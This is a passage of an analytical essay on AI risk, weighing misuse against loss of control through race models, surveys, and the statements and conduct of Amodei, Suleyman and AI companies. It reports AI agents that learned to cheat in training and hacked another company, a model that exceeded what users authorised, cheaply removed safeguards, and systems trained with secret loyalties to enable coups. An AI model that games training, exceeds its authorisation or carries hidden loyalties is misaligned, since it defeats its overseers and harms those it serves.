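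This would let a country protect itself from its own companies without first trusting its rival. The definition is weak, because a developer may not know whether it can control a system until after building and using it. OpenAI's hacking agents, for example, were supposed to be tools with a specific goal.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make Grace's considerations easier to compare. Countries A and B are both trying to build superintelligence. The outcome is worth 1 to A if A builds it first and keeps control, *v* if B does, and 0 if either country loses control.

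B races whatever A does. If A races too, it finishes first 80 percent of the time. If A goes slowly, it finishes first 50 percent of the time. A fast builder loses control 20 percent of the time and a slow one 5 percent. The value to A of racing is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × v = 0.64 + 0.16v

and the value of going slowly is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 × v = 0.475 + 0.4v

Going slowly is better only if *v* is more than about 0.69. A government should therefore slow down if it considers a rival's victory nearly as good as its own, but race if it considers that victory a disaster, even though racing carries a one in five chance of losing everything.

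The answer changes quickly with the chance that a fast builder loses control.

| Chance that a fast builder loses control | Going slowly is better for A if |
|---|---|
| 5% | *v* is above 1, so A would have to prefer B's victory to its own |
| 10% | *v* is above 0.91 |
| 20% | *v* is above 0.69 |
| 30% | *v* is above 0.40 |
| 50% | *v* is anything from 0 to 1 |

At a 50 percent risk, A should go slowly even if it considers life under B no better than extinction. The competition frame focuses on the difference between 1 and *v*, and the objection is that this difference matters only if the winner keeps control. Critics of racing don't need Tegmark's claim that everyone loses the race, because on these numbers a risk of about 41 percent is enough to make slowing down better at any *v* from 0 to 1.

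A reader who commented on Tegmark's post thought the crux was whether loss of control is more likely or worse than lasting authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei considered lasting authoritarianism more likely unless someone intervened, in which case his entente made sense. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". With a risk of that size and a low *v*, the example favours racing. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would make *v* negative, and the example may then favour racing even at a risk of 50 percent.

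The example also depends heavily on the assumption that B always races. Suppose instead that both go slowly and that A keeps its 80 percent chance of finishing first. The value to A is then

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95 × v = 0.76 + 0.19v

This is better for A than slowing down alone or racing, for any *v* between 0 and 1. B gains from the agreement too, but if B values a victory by A at less than about 0.74, it gains even more by promising to go slowly and then racing in secret. An agreement would therefore need inspections and a penalty for cheating, such as the threat of sabotage in MAIM.

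### How much care the leader can afford

In the example, racing comes with a fixed level of danger. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each side choose its own level in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of a race between AI developers. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care. A team gets 1 if its own AI wins and is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI wins and is safe. They call *e* enmity, and 1 − *e* is the same as *v*.

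Suppose there are two teams, each knows how skilled the other is, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, the other team can win by taking slightly less than *s* − *d*, which would be worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The team behind will therefore cut its precautions and overtake if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader can take at most

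s = d / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader takes only 0.2, and there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.4, the chance is 50 percent. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can afford complete safety.

In the model, therefore, hostility makes the winner more reckless as well as making a rival's victory look worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger. So can giving teams information about one another, because those that know the race is close cut more corners than those that know nothing about their rivals.

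This last result poses a problem for proposals to make AI companies more open about their progress, including Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators. But the model leaves out the agreements that real companies and governments can make, and information about a rival may make such an agreement possible. The model also assumes that the first team to finish decides everything, which would be false if several countries reached powerful AI gradually and at about the same time.

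### If alignment proves easy

Someone who expects alignment to be easy can accept this arithmetic and still want to race. If fast and slow builders both lose control only 5 percent of the time, A should race at any *v* below 1. This view has some support from the experiments in which training sharply reduced deception, and from OpenAI's finding that its product settings made attacks over a hundred times rarer. But OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat during training, and no one at the company had recognised the pattern.

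Someone who is unsure can average over the possibilities. Suppose a fast builder's risk is equally likely to be 5 percent or 50 percent, while a slow builder's risk is 5 percent either way. The fast builder's average risk is then 27.5 percent, and A should go slowly if *v* is above about 0.48. Even odds that alignment is easy therefore justify racing only if B's victory would be less than about half as good as A's own.

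Extreme pessimism also weakens the case for one country slowing down alone. If careful and careless builders both lose control half the time, going slowly does not reduce that risk, and A should again race at any *v* below 1. This may be why people who consider alignment extremely hard, such as Scher and colleagues, would halt the development of superintelligence everywhere instead of asking one country to take more care.

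### Whether autocracies would stop

Amodei gave the best-known argument against slowing down in January 2026. Amodei wrote that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", because the technology is so valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. In the example, this means that B always races.

He also gave reasons for thinking that *v* is low. He believes China's ruling party has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism, because it combines skill in AI with autocracy and high-tech surveillance. A country with a large enough lead might defeat the others as easily as people could defeat mice. Nuclear weapons might not deter it, because AI could help it find submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. The country might even take over through surveillance and propaganda, without giving others a clear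 moment to retaliate. Drones and cyberdefences would help only countries with comparable AI. The leader might also become very hard to catch, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

These are good reasons to fear a Chinese lead, but the last one is also a reason to fear an American lead. If AI systems build their successors faster than rivals can keep up, the people in charge may be unable to keep up either. In *The Race to What?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

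Amodei's claim that autocracies would keep developing AI is most convincing when only one side pauses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without worldwide enforcement, it might take a couple of years for a developer elsewhere to catch up.

They think enforcement is possible, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked these chips. The agreement would forbid any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000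 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let developers do more with fewer chips.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist, and restrictions on research would be much harder to check than restrictions on chips. Still, their proposal answers part of Amodei's argument. He calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and wants to use it to hold China back. Governments could also use it to check that both countries were keeping to an agreement.

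By September, Amodei was less sure that cooperation was hopeless. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he still insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the democracies, so they could slow down only for as long as their lead allowed.

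Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry reacted with hostility within two days of the essay's publication. This doesn't show that China would refuse to slow down if the United States did too, because Amodei's plan would have kept China behind. Trump opposed calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark that Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, attributes to a Reuters report. The two governments have since agreed to talk about AI, but neither has promised to develop it more slowly.

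### Catastrophic misuse and the value of time

Defenders of the misuse account can also reply that misuse could be just as permanent as loss of control. Scher and colleagues expect humanity to survive misuse, and they may be right about most wars and terrorist attacks. But survival would be less reassuring under a worldwide dictatorship with AI police, whose subjects might never get the chance to rebuild that survivors of a disaster have. If such a dictatorship is a realistic possibility, an account that considered only loss of control would be incomplete too.

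A policy can sometimes reduce both dangers. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because of misalignment, but they note that it would also keep terrorists and governments from getting more powerful tools. They concede that a halt would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and that it creates some risks of authoritarianism, though they consider these smaller than the risks of carrying on.

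Measures against proliferation can also allow more time for alignment work. If fewer groups have the chips and stolen weights to build advanced systems, fewer can join the race, and the leader can take more care. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, chip controls increase *d*, the size of the lead. They may also increase *e*, the level of enmity, because a country that can't buy chips is likely to become more hostile. If the lead doubles, the leader can take twice as much care if enmity stays the same, but no more than before if enmity also doubles.

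The leader also has to spend the extra time on safety. Under the misuse account, it has little reason to do so, because it should be trying to extend its lead over Beijing.

### The danger in power itself

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic problem is the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or rogue machines wield it. He thinks both sides concentrate on the wrong question. He worries most about what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. No one knows of such a recipe yet, but a superintelligence might do centuries of scientific work in a few years and could find one.

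Nielsen's main premise is that a deep understanding of the world is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics helped scientists develop modern materials and medicine, but it also led to nuclear weapons. To design a virus that delivers a gene therapy, a model needs knowledge of how viruses spread and evade the immune system, and a terrorist would want the same knowledge. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but he cites a group that removed such safeguards from an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars. Armies and some companies will also want models without these safeguards.

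Nielsen says people often take him to be worried about misuse rather than rogue AI, and he rejects that description. His objection is fair, because his argument also covers disasters that nobody intends. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) opens with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would be inert. They controlled the bomb and weren't misusing it by their own standards, but they didn't understand what they had built.

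Nielsen's most controversial claim is that alignment research may increase the danger. RLHF, the training method based on human ratings, made chatbots polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success then helped start the race to superintelligence. Companies will pay for this kind of safety because customers want it, but they have little reason to pay for defences outside their products. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

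That claim is hard to assess, because nobody knows how fast AI would have developed without RLHF. Companies might have found another way to make chatbots useful, or released worse-behaved ones. The argument also applies much better to methods that make products more attractive than to research on detecting deception. Nielsen accepts that people still need AI systems that don't go rogue. In 2026 he called loss of control important, but described it as a special case of too much concentrated destructive power.

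Nielsen would put more effort into making the world itself safer. The United States, for example, was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, including fireproof materials, alarms and inspections, while nobody tries to make matches that can't start a dangerous fire. Similar protection against engineered diseases might include buildings with much cleaner air. It would probably also need surveillance, which could itself lead to tyranny, and Nielsen says he has no full solution.

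Nielsen's position changes the worked example, because it casts doubt on the value of winning the race even with a superintelligence that stays under control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a superintelligence under its owner's control still has a 30 percent chance of leading to catastrophe if the owner raced, but a 10 percent chance if the owner went slowly and gave society time to prepare. Racing is then worth 0.448 + 0.112*v* to A, and going slowly is worth 0.4275 + 0.28*v*. A should go slowly if *v* is above about 0.12, compared with 0.69 before. Nielsen's argument therefore supports caution even for someone who is confident about alignment, provided society would use the time to build defences.

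### How AI researchers rank the dangers

The people quoted so far have mostly made AI risk their main subject, and AI researchers in general put the dangers in a different order. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. These five drew the most concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
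|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The list also included a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals were not set correctly, but that scenario didn't make the top five. The typical AI researcher of 2023 ranked information risks and misuse ahead of misalignment, much as Suleyman does.

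In the same survey, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Grace had found in the summer of 2022 that nearly half of more than 550 researchers gave a chance that high, as she reported in Time. These results are compatible with the ranking, because a respondent could, like Sunak, consider the gravest danger the least likely. The ranking doesn't show how respondents weighed likelihood against severity.

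The survey is also weak evidence about which danger is greater, because publishing at an AI conference doesn't make anyone an expert on terrorism, dictatorship or the control of machines far smarter than people. And the researchers answered in 2023, more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

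## The objection that the misuse account is convenient

Few of the 2,778 researchers in that survey run an AI company, so most of them gain little by worrying more about misuse than about misalignment. An executive does have a stake in which danger is greater. If the main danger is that terrorists or hostile states get hold of AI, he can go on building it while the government keeps it away from them, but if the main danger is the AI itself, he may have to stop. Critics can therefore object that the misuse account is convenient for the people who give it.

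### Three meanings of "convenient"

The critic may mean that the author is insincere and privately fears something else. To show that, the critic would need internal messages, testimony from colleagues, or conduct that makes sense only if the author rejects his own argument. A financial interest isn't enough, because people often sincerely believe things that benefit them.

Incentives could also select people who already believe that misuse is the graver danger, so that nobody has to lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 able engineers think misalignment is the gravest danger and 800 think misuse is. If 1 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second come to run AI companies, 2 executives will fear misalignment most and 32 will fear misuse most. Those who fear misalignment most would then make up 20 percent of the engineers but only about 6 percent of the executives,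 although nobody changed their mind. A researcher could test this by comparing the prior beliefs of people who took such jobs with those of people who turned them down.

Selection doesn't always favour the misuse account, though. In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said that people inside AI companies who really care about safety generally think they can make progress on it only by building the technology. That belief brings worried people into the industry too. The job seems to require a reason to build, and either fear of misalignment or fear of misuse can supply one.

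The last version of the objection is that, whatever the author believes, the measures he recommends may burden his rivals more than him. A critic can check this by examining whom each measure burdens. This version is the easiest to support, but it can't show that the misuse account is false. Laws against unlicensed surgery, for example, are a good idea even though surgeons benefit from them.

### Who pays for the remedies

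If the danger is other people's access to AI, the obvious remedies are closed weights, export controls and licences. Closed weights hurt companies such as Meta, which gave away Llama 2, and help companies that keep their models to themselves. Export controls hurt Chinese developers. Licences favour companies that can afford them. A $10 million licence, for example, would have used up less than 1 percent of the more than $1 billion Inflection had raised, but all the funding of a start-up with $10 million. None of these measures would stop a licensed American company from starting its next training run.

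Suleyman supported some form of all three. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* reports that in 2023 he wanted governments to license powerful AI and pointed to aircraft, which strict licensing had made "unbelievably safe". He thought the reasoning behind export controls could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful systems. He considered the new AI leaders more responsible than the heads of the older technology companies, which would make it easier to trust them with a licence.

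When Wiblin asked about open weights, Suleyman said the argument was "not great coming from someone like me", because he had raised a lot of money and seemed to be reinforcing his own success. He called it "a bit of a total conflict of interest", but still believed he was right and hoped others would make the argument too. Wiblin replied that he agreed with Suleyman and didn't run an AI company himself.

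That is a good way to handle a conflict of interest. The case against publishing every new model also doesn't depend on trusting Suleyman, since anyone can see that a company can't recall published weights.

He was less forthcoming about his own company's plans. Wiblin asked whether Inflection, which intended to train models up to 100 times larger than the leading ones, might be speeding up a dangerous race. Suleyman said he did not think the training run was "dangerous at that scale." He agreed with Wiblin's summary that even a much better chatbot would lack the autonomy and the ability to act in the world that could make it dangerous. This time he mentioned no conflict of interest, although he had more to lose from a ban on very large training runs, which would have stopped Inflection's main project, than from a ban on open weights, which would have affected Meta.

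He may well have been right about the run, because a system that can only talk has few ways to escape anyone's control. But developers have since turned chatbots into agents by training them further and giving them tools, so a more capable chatbot can lead sooner to a more dangerous agent.

Some of Suleyman's proposals would also have restricted Inflection. He disclosed how many chips it had and wanted the law to require audits of model size. He also told Axios that "when we're 100x larger" than the leading models of 2023, "we'll be welcoming government in". Inflection expected to reach that size within 18 months, so he was accepting oversight of his own company, but only after most of its growth. He left for Microsoft about six months after saying this, before anyone could see whether he would follow through.

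### The appeal of the competition frame

Karnofsky gave several reasons on Cold Takes for fearing that people would be drawn to the competition frame. People get more excited about helping the good side beat the bad side than about avoiding an unintended disaster that would hurt everyone. They also tend to be overconfident about which countries and companies are good. Finally, speeding up a favoured company is more likely to be lucrative and exciting than persuading people to slow down.

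He also thought people more easily fear falling behind a frightening rival than a bad long-run future caused by haste. Misaligned AI seemed particularly hard to take seriously, because it "sounds wacky and sci-fi-like" and people who worry about it seem to be picturing *The Terminator*.

These reasons explain how an industry could come to overrate competition without anyone being dishonest. But they are guesses about psychology, and Karnofsky doesn't offer measurements. The caution frame also has attractions. A researcher who warns of extinction can gain attention and funding, and many people enjoy feeling they have seen a danger others missed.

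The comparison with science fiction has also lost some of its force since he wrote in 2021. An official who found rogue AI too strange to discuss at the time can now read OpenAI's own account of how its agents broke into another company. Money has probably become a stronger influence since then, because AI companies are worth far more.

### Suleyman's advice on persuading officials

Suleyman also emphasised misuse because it persuaded people. When Wiblin asked him which arguments had made sceptics take AI seriously, he said that national security officials were "much more sober" than people in Silicon Valley, and could be reached by talking about misuse because they think in terms of bad actors and threats to the state. He said he had tried to frame *The Coming Wave* around the stability of the nation state for this reason.

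He said the "obsession with superintelligence" had failed. Policymakers who heard about machines taking over decided that the subject was speculative and not for them. Many people who barely knew the term AGI had heard of the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world to make more of them. His advice was to "avoid that side of things: focus on misuse".

This defence is reasonable up to a point. If an official sets up an office to audit models because of bioweapons, that office could later test them for deception. Campaigners who insist on discussing superintelligence first may not get an office. Energy advocates do the same when they present clean energy to one audience as climate policy and to another as a way to import less oil.

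Readers can't tell whether an author puts misuse first because he thinks it is the greater danger or because he thinks it is easier to explain. Suleyman described his approach to a podcast audience that already cared about AI safety. Someone who had only read the book, or seen him in the press calling the existential threat a distraction, would not have guessed that he considered misalignment "a super critical issue".

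Officials may also choose the wrong remedies. If an adviser tells a minister only about terrorists, she will guard model weights and screen customers, and think most of the work is done. If he later warns her that the systems themselves may be impossible to control, she may reasonably ask why he didn't say so before.

By his own account, the tactic was already out of date. He told Wiblin that superintelligence had still been a premature subject in 2020, but that ChatGPT and open models had since made persuasion "kind of easy". Everyone could now try a chatbot and imagine it 10 or 100 times better. Less than two months later, Rishi Sunak quoted a warning about extinction in a speech as prime minister, so at least one senior politician was evidently ready to listen.

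### What Suleyman's companies build and what he warns against

Suleyman's own statements may also be convenient for his company. On three occasions he has said that the gravest danger from AI systems themselves comes from a kind of design that the company said it was not building.

| Year | His company's plan | The design he warned against |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Inflection: a personal chatbot | Models that set their own goals without oversight, or improve themselves |
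| 2025 | Microsoft: a "humanist" superintelligence with limits on its autonomy | An unbounded superintelligence that keeps improving itself |
| 2026 | Microsoft: AI that stays subordinate to people | Systems trained to expect that they may be conscious and deserve independence |

He aimed the 2026 warning at a competitor. Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* describes an essay from that September in which he said Anthropic's way of training Claude could have "a disastrous impact on the wellbeing of humanity". He thinks AI systems have no feelings or preferences, and that training one to suspect otherwise could produce a new species that expects independence. NDTV Profit's *'Everybody Must Be Aligned'* reports that he also warned against systems that can choose their own objectives, earn money and own assets, because they would compete with people for resources. Microsoft published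 a draft code of conduct for "humanist" AI the same week.

The convenience may have an innocent explanation, since someone who believes that autonomous, self-improving AI is dangerous will build something else and warn people about what he refused to build. Nobody suspects a doctor of bias for warning against a drug she won't prescribe, though they might if she owned shares in the maker of a competing drug. Suleyman told Wiblin that he had chosen a direction that could make Inflection "extremely successful without needing to work on that", which suggests he was thinking about both safety and success.

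Suleyman's record partly supports the innocent explanation. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, judges his concern genuine because he was discussing these dangers long before ChatGPT, but also notes that it suits Microsoft's business. Companies that buy Office and Windows would be happy with AI of average intelligence that almost never made mistakes, and they need it to stay under their control. Suleyman could therefore choose the safer product without asking Microsoft to give up its main customers.

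A contract provides a third explanation for the period between his two jobs. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation". From March 2024 until the two companies revised the agreement in autumn 2025, nobody could tell whether he was holding back by choice or because the contract required it.

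One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether what he says changes with his commercial position, and part of it has. In 2023 he said that Inflection wasn't trying to build a superintelligence, and he cited its chatbot, Pi, which didn't write code, as an example of a model designed not to be general. Within weeks of the revised agreement he was leading a superintelligence team. In 2026 he announced MAI-Code-1, a coding model, and MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, according to TechRadar. He also told Goldman and Kahn that the White House adviser David Sacks was "totally right, we should accelerate", subject to making sure AI does no harm.

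The more important part has not changed. In 2023 he named autonomy and self-improvement as the capabilities to avoid, and a model that writes code when a programmer asks for it has neither. At Microsoft he still called a system that improves itself and sets its own objectives "the anti-goal", in a podcast interview quoted in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control*. Three statements in three years are also a small sample, in which anyone looking for a suspicious pattern can find one. The evidence so far is consistent with a sincere belief that has never required much sacrifice from his employer. His draft code offers a better test, because he wrote that Microsoft will "happily trade some autonomy for control". Outsiders can check whether it does so once customers want agents that work for weeks without supervision.

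### The developer or government as the misuser

An account of misuse would also be convenient for the companies and governments that hold the most powerful AI if it blamed only outsiders, such as terrorists, criminals and foreign dictators. Those companies and governments could misuse the AI too.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, studied how a small group could use AI to take over a country. In a summary of the same title, Forethought, the research group that published the study, names leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies. Suleyman and Amodei both lead AI projects, so a full list of possible misusers includes people in their position, though this is no evidence that either would attempt a coup.

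The study considers AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Such systems would make a coup easier in three ways:

- **Loyalty to a leader.** A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will follow him, and some may refuse. He could replace them with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalties.** A developer could train a system to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If the army later bought that system, the developer would have agents inside it.
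- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives could keep the best system for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack until they were strong enough to act.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes to such a coup. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

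The remedies for the third danger look quite different from those for terrorism. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse by their own staff, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most advanced systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A policy that only restricts access could make this danger worse by leaving fewer people able to resist.

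A rough model shows why sharing might help. Suppose that *n* organisations have equally powerful AI, that each has a 1 percent chance of attempting a takeover, and that each of the others has an independent 50 percent chance of being able to stop it. The chance of a successful takeover is then roughly

n × 0.01 × (1/2)^(n − 1)

This comes to 1 percent with one or two holders, 0.3 percent with five and 0.02 percent with ten. The numbers are invented, but they show that a society can get most of this protection from a handful of holders, without giving the weights to everyone, including terrorists. The protection depends on the holders being independent. If all ten rented the same model from one company, a secret loyalty in that model could disable all of them.

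A coup would also increase the danger from misaligned AI. A plotter who replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems removes the people who could have noticed that the systems were misbehaving. If the systems had aims of their own, they would already hold much of the power they needed to take over.

Suleyman told Wiblin that concentrated power was as bad as proliferation, and at DeepMind he spent years trying to give outsiders some oversight. He helped set up a Google ethics board of nine independent members, who had no legal power to block anything and would see only what the company chose to show them. The appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, led to protests, and the board collapsed within about a week. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then dropped a plan to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a duty to consider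 everyone its work affected. Suleyman said that those in power naturally don't want outside oversight.

This is some of the best evidence against the charge of insincerity, because he was trying to limit the power of his own employer. It is also a reason to doubt voluntary oversight, including any Microsoft might offer.

Amodei is more direct about companies like his own, and his account is not very convenient for him because it includes them among the possible misusers of AI. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranks AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a risk, because they control large data centres, understand the models best and reach up to hundreds of millions of users, whom they could "brainwash" through their products. He writes that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". In a podcast interview reported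 by Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in a few companies, almost by accident.

Some critics think Anthropic's practice falls short of this. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that calling Claude's guidelines a constitution risks obscuring who controls the model's behaviour and who is accountable for it. A country's constitution usually limits the people who govern, while Claude's mainly describes how a product should behave, and Anthropic can rewrite it. The New Yorker's *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* (2026) describes the document as a "striking transfer of public responsibility" from constitutional government to private firms.

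### When motive matters

An author with a bad motive can still make a sound argument. Whether DNA synthesisers are getting cheaper, or whether open models trail closed ones by months or years, doesn't depend on who profits from the answer. A critic who has shown only that the misuse account is convenient still has to find the mistake in it.

Motive matters more when readers have to take the author's word. Few people outside Inflection could judge how dangerous its next model would be, so they had to rely partly on Suleyman's word, and people rightly give less weight to the word of someone with money at stake. Audits and independent evaluators would let outsiders check such assurances, which would help honest executives and expose dishonest ones.

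Warnings about misalignment attract the same suspicion. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". NDTV Profit reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, praised Suleyman's intervention in September 2026 and contrasted it with the "histrionics" of some AI companies. A company that says its product might take over the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. When Microsoft adopted the word "superintelligence" in 2025, Goldman and Kahn called it better marketing than science. A slowdown can also benefit whoever is ahead when it begins.

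Both accounts can be good for business, so a reader can't choose between them by asking which one its author profits from. But if governments acted on them, measures against terrorists would leave most of a company's research untouched, while serious measures against misalignment would restrict it directly. An executive who warns of misalignment can therefore be asked to show that he will accept the restrictions.

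### The costs companies accepted in 2026

Some companies did delay or halt some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what its users authorised. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

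Anthropic also put government business at risk. A columnist in the Church Times wrote that its $200 million contract with the Pentagon was in doubt because of the scruples built into Claude, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had denounced AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The dispute was about how a government may use AI, so we can learn little from it about misalignment. But it suggests that Anthropic takes possible misuse by its own government seriously enough to risk losing money.

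In February, however, Anthropic had weakened the most demanding promise in its safety policy, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now allows Anthropic to continue without adequate safeguards in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

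A respectable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But a company that simply didn't want to lose money would say the same thing.

The way to weigh such evidence is to ask how much more likely it would be if the company were sincere than if it cared only about profit:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if sincere) / P(evidence if only profit matters)

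Suppose a sincere company would pause some training after a serious incident 90 percent of the time, and a purely commercial one would do so 60 percent of the time, since it would also fear lawsuits and regulators. A pause then multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 1.5. Suppose also that a sincere company would drop a costly pledge 40 percent of the time and a commercial one 80 percent of the time. Dropping the pledge then halves those odds. After both events, someone who began 50 percent confident that Anthropic was sincere would be 43 percent confident, only slightly lower.

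Other people will choose different numbers, but outsiders can't learn much from a pause that follows a public embarrassment, because almost any sensible company would pause then. They would learn far more from the kind of pause Anthropic promised in its old pledge, in which a company stops before anything has gone wrong, while its rivals keep going.
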